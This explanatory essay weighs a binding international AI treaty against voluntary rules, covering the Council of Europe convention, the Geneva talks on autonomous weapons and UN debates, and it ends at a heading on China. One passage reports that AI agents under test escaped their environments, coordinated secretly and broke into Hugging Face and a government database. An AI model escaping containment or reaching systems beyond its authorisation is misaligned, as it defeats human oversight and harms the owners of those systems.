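# Should there be a binding international treaty governing artificial intelligence?

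## Binding treaties, voluntary rules and the case for each

A binding international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would be a written agreement in which states, or bodies such as the European Union, accept duties under international law about how people build and use AI. One already exists. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Almost everything else governments have agreed internationally on AI is soft law, meaning principles, codes, declarations and resolutions that states or companies endorse without legal obligation. There is now political debate over whether soft law is enough.

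Pope Francis (2023) made one of the broadest requests for a treaty in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the World Day of Peace of 1 January 2024. He urged the world's nations to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI "in its many forms". His main argument was that states remain responsible for regulating AI at home, but the technology is global, so international organisations have to help states reach agreements and coordinate their enforcement. He also thought it insufficient to presume that the people who design algorithms will act ethically, and wanted bodies that examine the ethical issues and protect those whom AI affects. He wanted the treaty to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and he wanted the poor and powerless to have a say in it.

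The harms Francis listed don't all need a treaty to the same degree. He worried about software deciding who gets a mortgage, a job or asylum, which a national parliament can regulate on its own. He also worried about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. A country that restricts its own use of these weapons is still exposed to countries that don't. Francis noted that AI has no single definition and called it "a galaxy of different realities". A treaty covering all of AI would therefore have to be very general.

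His successor, Leo XIV, has put more weight on institutions. Leo's encyclical (a formal teaching letter), the Vatican's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), presents technology as not inherently an enemy of humanity. It also called for robust regulation, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*. On 30 October 2026, Leo told AI researchers at the Vatican that the ethical principles are already known but the world lacks institutions to put them into practice. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight, and ways to challenge decisions and remedy harm. The same day, he urged the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to move toward banning lethal autonomous weapons, as Silverman (2026) reported in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*. The ban he urged in these remarks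 concerned weapons; for other AI, he described what oversight should accomplish and left its legal form open.

### How a treaty comes to bind

Negotiators first agree on a text, which by itself binds no one. A state then signs to show that it intends to join. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the general rules for treaties, a signatory must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to fulfill the duties in the text. It legally consents to those duties later by ratifying the treaty, often after a domestic vote. In the United States, a president who submits a treaty to the Senate needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present.

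Even then, the duties may not begin, because the treaty must first enter into force, which usually requires a set number of ratifications. The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty required ratification by 44 named states, so that no country with nuclear technology could stand aside while the others gave up testing. The United States and China signed in 1996 but never ratified, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. A low threshold avoids this delay, but the treaty may then take effect without the countries that matter most.

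Once in force, a treaty imposes duties on states. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law directly; in others, including the United Kingdom, parliament has to legislate first. Domestic law is important for AI because private companies build the leading systems, and a treaty would ordinarily reach such a company only through the law of a country where it operates or sells its products.

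Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. If only a handful of countries host the strongest AI developers, a treaty that a hundred other countries ratify could leave those developers' home governments unbound. Members can still put pressure on outsiders. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, agreed to restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive. That pressure relied on access to members' markets, so an AI treaty would need members with markets, chips or data centres that outsiders could not easily do without.

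Once a state joins a treaty, legal force adds less than the word "binding" suggests. Other parties gain a legal claim if the state breaks the rules, and it can't cite its own domestic law as an excuse. But no world police force can make it comply, and international courts hear disputes only between states that have accepted their jurisdiction.

### The voluntary alternative

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, maintains a database of more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, and the vast majority are non-binding, as Hoxtell (2025) observed in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. Hoxtell, a researcher at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, attributed the preference for voluntary rules to fast-moving technology, rivalry between governments with different goals, and the difficulty of including everyone fairly in the talks.

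The OECD issued its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Governments that adopt them agree to promote AI that benefits people, respects human rights and the rule of law, is transparent, robust and safe, and has someone accountable for it. All 38 OECD members have adopted them, along with ten other countries and the EU. The OECD tracks what governments do and can mildly embarrass those that fall behind, but it cannot rule that a government has breached the principles.

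In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It sets out eleven actions, including testing systems for risks before release, publishing their capabilities and limits, protecting them against theft, and sharing information about incidents. Since February 2025 companies have been able to report on their own practices through an OECD questionnaire. The OECD publishes the answers, so outsiders can compare what companies claim, but it does not inspect the companies.

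A series of summits has produced voluntary commitments but no body to inspect compliance. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would treat as intolerable and how they would keep risks below that level. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do so. Further summits followed in Paris in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, and in New Delhi a year later.

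The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, with more than 120 sponsors. China led the second, in July, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, with more than 140. Such resolutions are only recommendations, but these two show that each rival could gather most of the world behind a non-binding text.

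UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-Level Advisory Body of experts on AI, whose final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), considered an international agency but did not recommend one for the time being. The members saw a shortage of shared scientific understanding and coordination, and proposed to address that first. They added that if risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. The argument is reasonable, but such an institution takes years to build, and if states wait for the risks to worsen before creating it, it might not be ready in time.

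The General Assembly acted on two of their proposals in August 2025, creating a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses existing research and publishes annual reports, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments and other interested parties, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can write binding rules or carry out inspections. If rival governments accept the panel's findings, however, later treaty talks would be easier.

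### Arguments for binding rules

Francis's argument from scale is the most familiar one. A model trained in one country can reach users everywhere within hours, and so can fraud or a cyberattack committed with it. This supports common rules, but a treaty is only one way to get them. The EU's AI Act already binds foreign companies that want European customers. National laws of that kind don't work when the harm comes from a developer with no business in the country, or from another government.

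Competition gives a better reason for a treaty. Suppose two states each choose whether to hold back on some dangerous kind of AI or to race ahead. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. (The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for now.) Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, 4 against 3 or 1 against 0, so both race and end up with 1. A joint declaration doesn't change these scores, but a treaty that deducts 2 points for racing could make holding back the better choice if detection is likely enough. If the chance of detection is *p*, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 4 − 2*p* on average, which is less than the 3 points for holding back only when *p* is more than one half. Without a penalty or a high enough chance of detection, racing remains the better choice under a treaty,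 as it does under a declaration.

But the payoffs may be different. If racing alone were worth only 2, say because an accident would hurt the racer as well, then holding back would be the best response to a rival who holds back. Each side would only need to trust the other, and a sincere public promise might be enough. So some of the disagreement about legal force is about how much a state or company would gain by being the only one to cheat.

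Supporters of a treaty also point out how easily a voluntary promise can be dropped. In 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons. It removed that pledge from its website in February 2025, and its executives cited global competition for AI leadership as part of the context. States can leave treaties too, though less easily. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. The treaty's legal force delayed their exit and drew some publicity to it, but did not keep them in once they saw a military threat from a neighbouring country.

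Experience with tobacco suggests two further benefits of a binding treaty. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* (2021) reviews the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, a framework convention, meaning it sets general principles and institutions and leaves detail to national law or to later agreements called protocols. The treaty's governing body and permanent secretariat maintain attention to the subject between meetings. And when a foreign investor challenged Uruguay's tobacco rules before a tribunal, Uruguay could cite the treaty in its defence, which proved very important. A small country might want the same protection against a large AI company.

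### Arguments for soft law

The same tobacco article concedes two drawbacks of treaties. Talks can collapse or produce a treaty that doesn't work, and they cost a lot up front for benefits that arrive late. States adopted the tobacco treaty's protocol on illicit trade in 2012, but it didn't come into force until 2018. In AI, G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 and had a voluntary code by October, whereas the Council of Europe set up its first committee on a possible AI treaty in September 2019 and opened the finished text for signature five years later. Voluntary rules are also faster to revise, since governments can update a set of principles at one meeting, while an amendment to a treaty normally needs states to consent again.

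The slowness of treaties matters more because it is unclear what the rules should say. Hoxtell calls this difficulty the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody can tell what a technology will do, so the rules may well be wrong; by the time people can tell, companies and customers have settled into habits that are hard to undo. Advocates of soft law usually cite the first half of the dilemma. When the Council of Europe consulted more than 200 participants in 2021, a minority, particularly from business and technical circles, feared that rigid or uniform rules would stifle innovation or fall behind the technology. Some thought voluntary self-regulation could even replace binding measures. The second half of the dilemma counts against soft law, because habits also become harder to undo while governments wait. A framework convention with later protocols is an attempt to address both problems,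 but it can be slow, as the six years needed for the tobacco protocol show.

Binding terms can also discourage participation, because governments sign more readily when they risk less. Hoxtell reports that in the Council of Europe talks many EU governments, and the European Commission too, preferred a looser text with many members to an ambitious one with few. Campaign groups objected that the result might be a declaration of principles with little legal force. If they are right, a treaty can require the full effort of ratification and still be little stronger than the voluntary code it was meant to improve on. Yet voluntary texts do not guarantee wide agreement either, as the American and British refusals in Paris showed. A long list of signatories also does not mean that all of them had influence. Hoxtell finds that the United States, China and the EU dominate the discussion and that poorer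 countries are underrepresented.

### What happens to treaties and promises in practice

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed quantitative studies of whether treaties in general achieve what their makers intend. Their search covered 11 databases and 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 evaluations. The team then statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality evaluations in a meta-analysis.

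Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Of the features that drafters can choose, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to improve results. It is a little unclear how firmly to take this last finding. The study's significance statement lists treaties with enforcement, alongside those on trade and finance, as exceptions to the general failure, but in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman write only that enforcement "could" make other treaties more effective. The cautious version seems safer, because governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already mean to comply, in which case their intentions, rather than the mechanism, would explain the better results.

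A similar problem affects the whole literature, because treaties aren't assigned to countries at random. A treaty can look more effective than it is if the first states to join would have behaved well anyway, or less effective if states negotiate hardest over problems that are getting worse. The 224 studies also cover only a small fraction of the more than 250,000 existing treaties. The average result is still discouraging for supporters of an AI treaty, since the proposals mostly concern human rights or security, two of the fields with poor records, but it is less clear that the average applies to AI. Trade treaties may work because a country that loses access to a market is harmed immediately. An AI treaty that controlled access to chips or customers might have some of the same effect, though no one has tested this.

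The review also found that treaties that work seem to do so more through socialisation and norms, meaning what governments come to expect of one another, than through long-term legal processes. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites this in a discussion of vaccine treaties. The finding complicates the case for legal force, because a declaration can spread norms too. But Hoffman and colleagues reviewed evaluations of treaties and did not compare treaties with voluntary codes, so their result doesn't show that soft law would have done better.

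Evidence on voluntary rules comes from companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration from 2023, applying a detailed rubric to what each had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

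A zero there means the researchers found no public evidence. A firm might guard its weights well without disclosing how, so the scores probably understate good conduct in security. They may overstate it where a company's conduct falls short of what it publishes. Still, if outsiders are supposed to rely on a promise, a company that publishes no evidence of keeping it has already failed in a sense.

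The Seoul promise is easier to check, because it required companies to publish something. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by which time twenty had signed up. Most of the signatories therefore published a policy, though each wrote its own thresholds and can rewrite them. Neither count shows whether the same companies would have done more under a treaty, because no comparable group of developers has worked under one. A treaty's first test would be whether governments carried it into their own law, and these studies did not measure how governments behave.

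## The Council of Europe convention and the talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have tried to write binding rules for AI in two places. At the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, they finished a treaty on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it excludes national defence. In Geneva, they have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and still haven't agreed to negotiate a treaty. Voting rules explain part of the difference, because only the Council of Europe's members could vote in Strasbourg, while any single government can block a decision in Geneva. They don't explain all of it, since the United States had no vote in Strasbourg and still got much of what it wanted.

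### What the convention requires

The Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) covers AI systems from design to retirement where they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its principles are human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Some bind governments more strongly than others. Governments must ensure accountability for harm, but they have to promote reliability only "as appropriate", and for safe innovation they are only called on to set up supervised testing environments.

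The duties on remedies are more concrete. If a welfare agency uses an AI system to decide who receives a disability benefit, the government must ensure that the agency documents the system and gives that information to the bodies authorised to see it and, where appropriate, to the claimant. The information must be good enough for the claimant to contest the decision, and the claimant must have an authority to complain to. However, governments owe remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations already require them.

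Governments must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, including testing before first use where appropriate. They must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The drafters listed no such uses, so each government decides for itself.

Each party to the convention must set up independent oversight at home and report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, then periodically. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes amicably, but it has no inspectors and no power to punish. A party can leave on a little over three months' notice, about half the notice required under the landmine treaty.

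How much a government would have to change is unclear. The Council of Europe (2024) writes in its explanatory report on the treaty that the drafters did not intend to create new human rights, and that existing laws may be enough to comply. A country with strong data-protection and discrimination law might change very little. But its courts would gain a clearer basis for applying existing rights to AI, which could matter to a benefit claimant even if parliament passed no new laws.

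The convention has no duties specific to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include products built on them, but the convention sets no special tests or limits for the most capable models. It exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with rights. A company that trained a dangerous model and kept it in-house might therefore fall outside the convention until it released the model.

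### Companies and national security

The negotiators argued hardest over whether the treaty should cover private companies. EU officials wanted it to cover them by default and let governments exempt them. The American negotiators, backed by Canada, Japan and the UK, wanted a treaty on public bodies that governments could extend to companies. Hoxtell, who interviewed seven people for his account, traces the American position to domestic law. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could direct federal agencies and their contractors but not the rest of industry.

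The Americans largely won. Every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", but it can do so either by applying the treaty's own principles and duties or by taking "other appropriate measures". A government that did nothing about these companies would be in breach, so Hoxtell slightly overstates the case in calling the private sector excluded unless a government opts in. But the minimum is low, and the explanatory report accepts voluntary measures as one way to meet it. A government could perhaps fulfil its binding duty by persuading companies to follow a voluntary code, which is close to what opponents of a treaty recommend.

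When it signs or ratifies, each party must declare which option it has chosen. The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists three declarations. Norway declared in September 2024 that it would apply the principles and duties to private companies. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" in May 2025 without specifying any. In May 2026, the EU took the same option as Norway but tied it to its AI Act. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) requires the EU to carry out the convention exclusively through that act and other relevant EU law. The treaty therefore creates no separate rules for European companies. If the EU later loosened the AI Act, it would also change how it meets its treaty duties, and the other parties could object only if the result fell below the convention's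 very general standards.

The two sides reversed their positions on national security, which American officials wanted the treaty to cover. They reasoned that governments with poor human-rights records, such as China's, could then not join without accepting limits on how their security services use AI. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, had no mandate to agree. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility, and they had just insisted on removing it from the AI Act as well.

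The Americans gave way. Parties don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although the text records an understanding that such activities will respect international law, a phrase that campaign groups fought for. The convention covers ordinary police work but excludes national defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 keeps defence out of the organisation's work. The EU has since told the Commission not to discuss national security at the Conference of the Parties, so the convention's largest prospective member will not help to narrow the exemption later.

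### Breadth or depth

Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which campaign on digital rights, wanted a much stricter treaty. In Hoxtell's account, groups like these asked for explicit bans on unacceptable uses, independent oversight, and human-rights law that would take priority over national discretion. Some also wanted compulsory assessments at the design stage. They argued that companies cause most of the risk to rights, and AlgorithmWatch warned that leaving companies out of the treaty "would send a dangerous signal". They also feared that governments would use national security as a blanket excuse for abuses.

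Thomas Schneider, who chaired the talks, answered that effective rules had to be binding but flexible enough for countries with different legal systems. European governments would lose little by accepting a looser text, since the AI Act would apply to their own companies whatever the treaty contained. Campaigners won a duty to assess risks to human rights and democracy, but governments excluded them from the drafting group and classified its documents. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, examined the available negotiating documents and concluded that the talks had lowered the level of protection.

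Weakening the rules on companies did attract signatures that a stricter text would probably have lost. Eleven observer states took part in the talks, and five of them have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The Holy See also took part but has not signed, despite Pope Francis's call for a treaty. One of Hoxtell's interviewees, a government participant in the talks, thought American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. If that is right, the negotiators weakened the rules for everyone and will not get the member they most wanted in exchange. Parties may amend their declarations at any time, and the explanatory report says their approaches to companies are expected to develop, but nothing obliges them to become stricter.

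### Still short of five ratifications

The convention is not in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch register listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification, by the EU, on 15 May 2026, and news coverage through early December mentions no others. Some websites wrongly state that the convention took effect in 2025 or that the UN concluded an AI treaty in 2026.

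For the convention to take effect, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU counts as one signatory but is not a member of the Council. All 27 EU countries are members, but their governments decided that only the Union should join the convention, so they can't supply the missing ratifications under the current plan. At least three will have to come from the 15 other members that have signed, among them the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories ratified before the end of December 2026, it would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

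That threshold is low compared with the nuclear test ban's, which requires ratification by 44 named states, and the convention will probably meet it. It is less certain what the first parties will do with the Conference. They must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year, and the EU wants 27 votes, one for each of its countries. If the EU and four other parties joined, and those four had one vote each, the EU would control 27 of the 31 votes. The others may well refuse, in which case EU governments could join individually alongside the Union.

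The convention also requires consensus to admit outsiders. Hoxtell describes it as universally open, but a country that took no part in negotiating it needs an invitation that every existing party consents to.

### What a weapons treaty would prohibit

The Council of Europe convention excludes defence, so states discuss autonomous weapons in another forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and five protocols on particular weapons. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, and supporters of new rules often cite it as a precedent.

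Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and helps victims of war, has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately understand or foresee. It would regulate other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets, the area and length of time in which they operate, and the situations in which soldiers use them, and by requiring that a person supervise them and be able to switch them off. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, similarly wants to ban systems that target people and those that no one can use with meaningful human control, and to oblige states to keep such control over all others.

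Both proposals would prohibit a drone that searches a town for soldiers and fires when its sensors find a match, but they could allow a ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles, because that system attacks objects in a small area while a crew watches.

Russia and the United States have long maintained that the existing laws of war are enough. Those laws already forbid attacks on civilians and attacks whose civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain. They apply whatever the weapon, and American officials have argued that autonomy could make some attacks more precise. The ICRC replies that the laws require judgments about a particular attack, which a commander can't make properly without knowing what the weapon will strike, and when and where. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on whether a commander can make those judgments adequately when launching the weapon.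 If so, the existing rules may be enough. If the judgments depend on circumstances that change after launch, new limits on time, place and target would provide protection that the existing rules can't.

### The November 2026 conference

In October 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president jointly asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. Three years later the aim was only to start negotiating one. Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had drafted a mandate for 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol. Earlier in October, seven countries from different regions had asked for a faster schedule, with 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027.

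The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November. Halfway through the meeting, Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up about three quarters of its membership and could have opened negotiations that week under a two-thirds rule.

However, the CCW works by consensus, so a decision fails if any participating state formally objects. If each of 128 states were 99% likely to accept a given text, and each decided independently, the chance that all of them accepted would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. Real governments don't decide independently, and a lone objector often gives in to avoid blame. But an objector with a powerful ally has less reason to give in, and Russia had the United States as an ally.

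Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording was then weakened. By Thursday evening delegates had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday the text became a "framework protocol", a term hardly any of those present could explain. By 2 a.m. on Saturday it had become a plan to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with no mention of whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

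Løvold openly favours a treaty, and some of his account of a closed meeting is second-hand, but the result is not in dispute. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), government experts will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should have legal force. They also work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for binding rules.

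The Swiss foreign ministry nevertheless called the outcome a significant step forward. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces its statement next to a much gloomier news report. The ministry had reason to be generous, since a Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference, but its view has some merit. The previous mandate, from 2023, called only for "elements" of a possible instrument, whereas this one calls for the instrument itself. If the experts produce detailed prohibitions by 2028, other governments could adopt that text elsewhere, even if Russia objects.

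### Negotiating outside the CCW

States have negotiated weapons bans outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) before. In May 1996 its members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to sign a ban within 14 months. They met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds majority to decide, so no single state could block the text. The United States asked for exceptions, did not get them and stayed out. In December, 122 states signed the ban. A similar group of states banned cluster munitions in 2008.

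Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could follow the same path, or go through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. Løvold reported that 163 countries backed a UN resolution on 29 October 2026, and he took this as a sign of wide support for controls on AI weapons, though not all of those countries would necessarily join a treaty.

A treaty on autonomous weapons written without the main military powers would probably not bind them, just as the landmine ban does not bind Russia, China, India and the United States, which never joined. The ban still had some effect on countries outside it. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, although the United States approved a shipment to Ukraine in 2024. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have less influence on outsiders, because most armies could give up mines without losing much, while several now regard autonomy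 as central to how they will fight. The recent departures from the landmine treaty also suggest that even members reconsider when they feel threatened.

Leaving the CCW also wouldn't end the pressure to dilute the text. The United States had no vote in Strasbourg, but it won its concession on companies because the other governments wanted its signature. Governments that negotiate on autonomous weapons elsewhere would have to decide early whether they want the strictest rules they can agree on among themselves or rules that the United States might one day accept. The Oslo negotiators chose the strictest rules and refused the exceptions the United States wanted, which is partly why the landmine treaty has clear rules but incomplete membership.

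## Which governments, companies and publics want binding rules

The landmine ban did some good without the largest military powers. A treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would be harder to make work without the United States and China, because their companies build nearly all of these models. Neither government has offered to accept binding limits on them, and lack of their consent is the most likely reason such a treaty would fail. Many other governments want international rules, though fewer have asked for a treaty than some news reports suggest.

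### The UN debate after the July break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environments, coordinated over an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The UN's scientific panel published its own account as the General Assembly opened in September. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026).

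Finland and Norway gathered support for the broadest joint statement of the week, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

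The first signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Neither the United States nor China signed. France and Britain were also missing from the first list, although ministers from both argued for international rules that week.

The call is itself soft law and does not ask for a treaty. A government could sign it, explore an institution for several years and decide against one. Mandatory testing would require a law, but the signatories left open whether that law should be national or international. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the call as a demand for binding international oversight, which goes further than the text.

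Two of the signatories went further in their own speeches. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said states should explore all options, including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, which would be a treaty. His wording was tentative, so "proposes" in Garekar's headline is a little strong. He thought it was too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. But he wanted shared rules and perhaps an institution that does for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common international legal framework.

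Consent to a binding AI treaty might follow the pattern of the 1992 UN climate convention. The United States and China both ratified that convention, since its duties were general. Five years later, negotiators added the Kyoto Protocol, with binding limits on the emissions of rich countries. The United States never ratified the protocol. China did, but the protocol set no limit on its emissions. An AI framework convention could attract both countries at first and lose one or both when the parties tried to add limits.

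The Security Council could in principle bypass ratification, because it can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. In 2004 it used that power to require all states to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. France, which held the Council's presidency in September 2026, convened its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and the French foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN. But five countries can veto a Council decision, and two of them, the United States and Russia, opposed international controls at that meeting. The United States rejected new global governance outright. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to rest on consensus, the same rule that let Russia hold up the weapons talks in November.

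### What Guterres is asking for

In June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an international AI agency inspired by the IAEA, while noting that only member states could create one. In July, at the Security Council's first formal debate on AI, he welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body (*International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, United Nations). His expert group then declined to recommend an agency for the time being, and the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a dialogue instead.

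By September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was asking for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he urged governments to develop it within a year. He wanted countries to share an understanding of new risks, have credible and independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

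Calling a document a "risk management framework" does not make it binding. The best-known document with that title, which the US standards agency NIST issued in 2023, is voluntary. If the General Assembly adopted Guterres's framework by resolution, it would be a recommendation. It would have to be a treaty to bind anyone, and a year is very short for that. The Council of Europe took five years to get from its first committee to a finished text. Guterres may have concluded that a voluntary framework is what governments could agree on quickly. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will decide whether to pursue the request.

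### Why the United States refuses

American governments have opposed binding international rules on AI to different degrees. President Biden's administration treated AI as a subject for diplomacy. His secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the Security Council that AI could do enormous good but could also threaten international peace, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*. The administration led the first General Assembly resolution on AI, and it signed the Council of Europe convention after weakening the convention's rules on companies. It did not ratify the convention, and most of what it asked of American developers was voluntary.

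President Trump's administration opposes a global framework for governing AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of their standards. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a global framework and urged governments to see AI primarily as an opportunity, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He said his government would encourage the technology instead of restraining it, but promised to watch it closely.

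The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about losing control of AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a new global governance structure. He instead offered other countries a share in the benefits of American technology. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) sets the refusal in the context of the race with China.

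The race with China is a good reason for the United States not to limit its AI development alone. It is a weaker reason to refuse a treaty that would limit both countries, unless American officials expect to win or expect China to cheat. Some probably expect both. If so, the situation resembles the invented example in which racing alone gave the best result, and only a treaty likely to detect violations would change the incentives. The argument that regulation stifles breakthroughs is different because it applies to national rules as much as to international ones and does not depend on whether China can be trusted.

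In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The plan would use AI to police an existing ban and would not restrict AI developers, but it suggests he objects less to binding rules in general than to rules on a technology in which he thinks the United States leads. Congress could still pass strict AI laws at home over the next two years, but it couldn't join a treaty by itself, because the president negotiates treaties and decides whether to ratify them.

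### What China supports, and what it has not accepted

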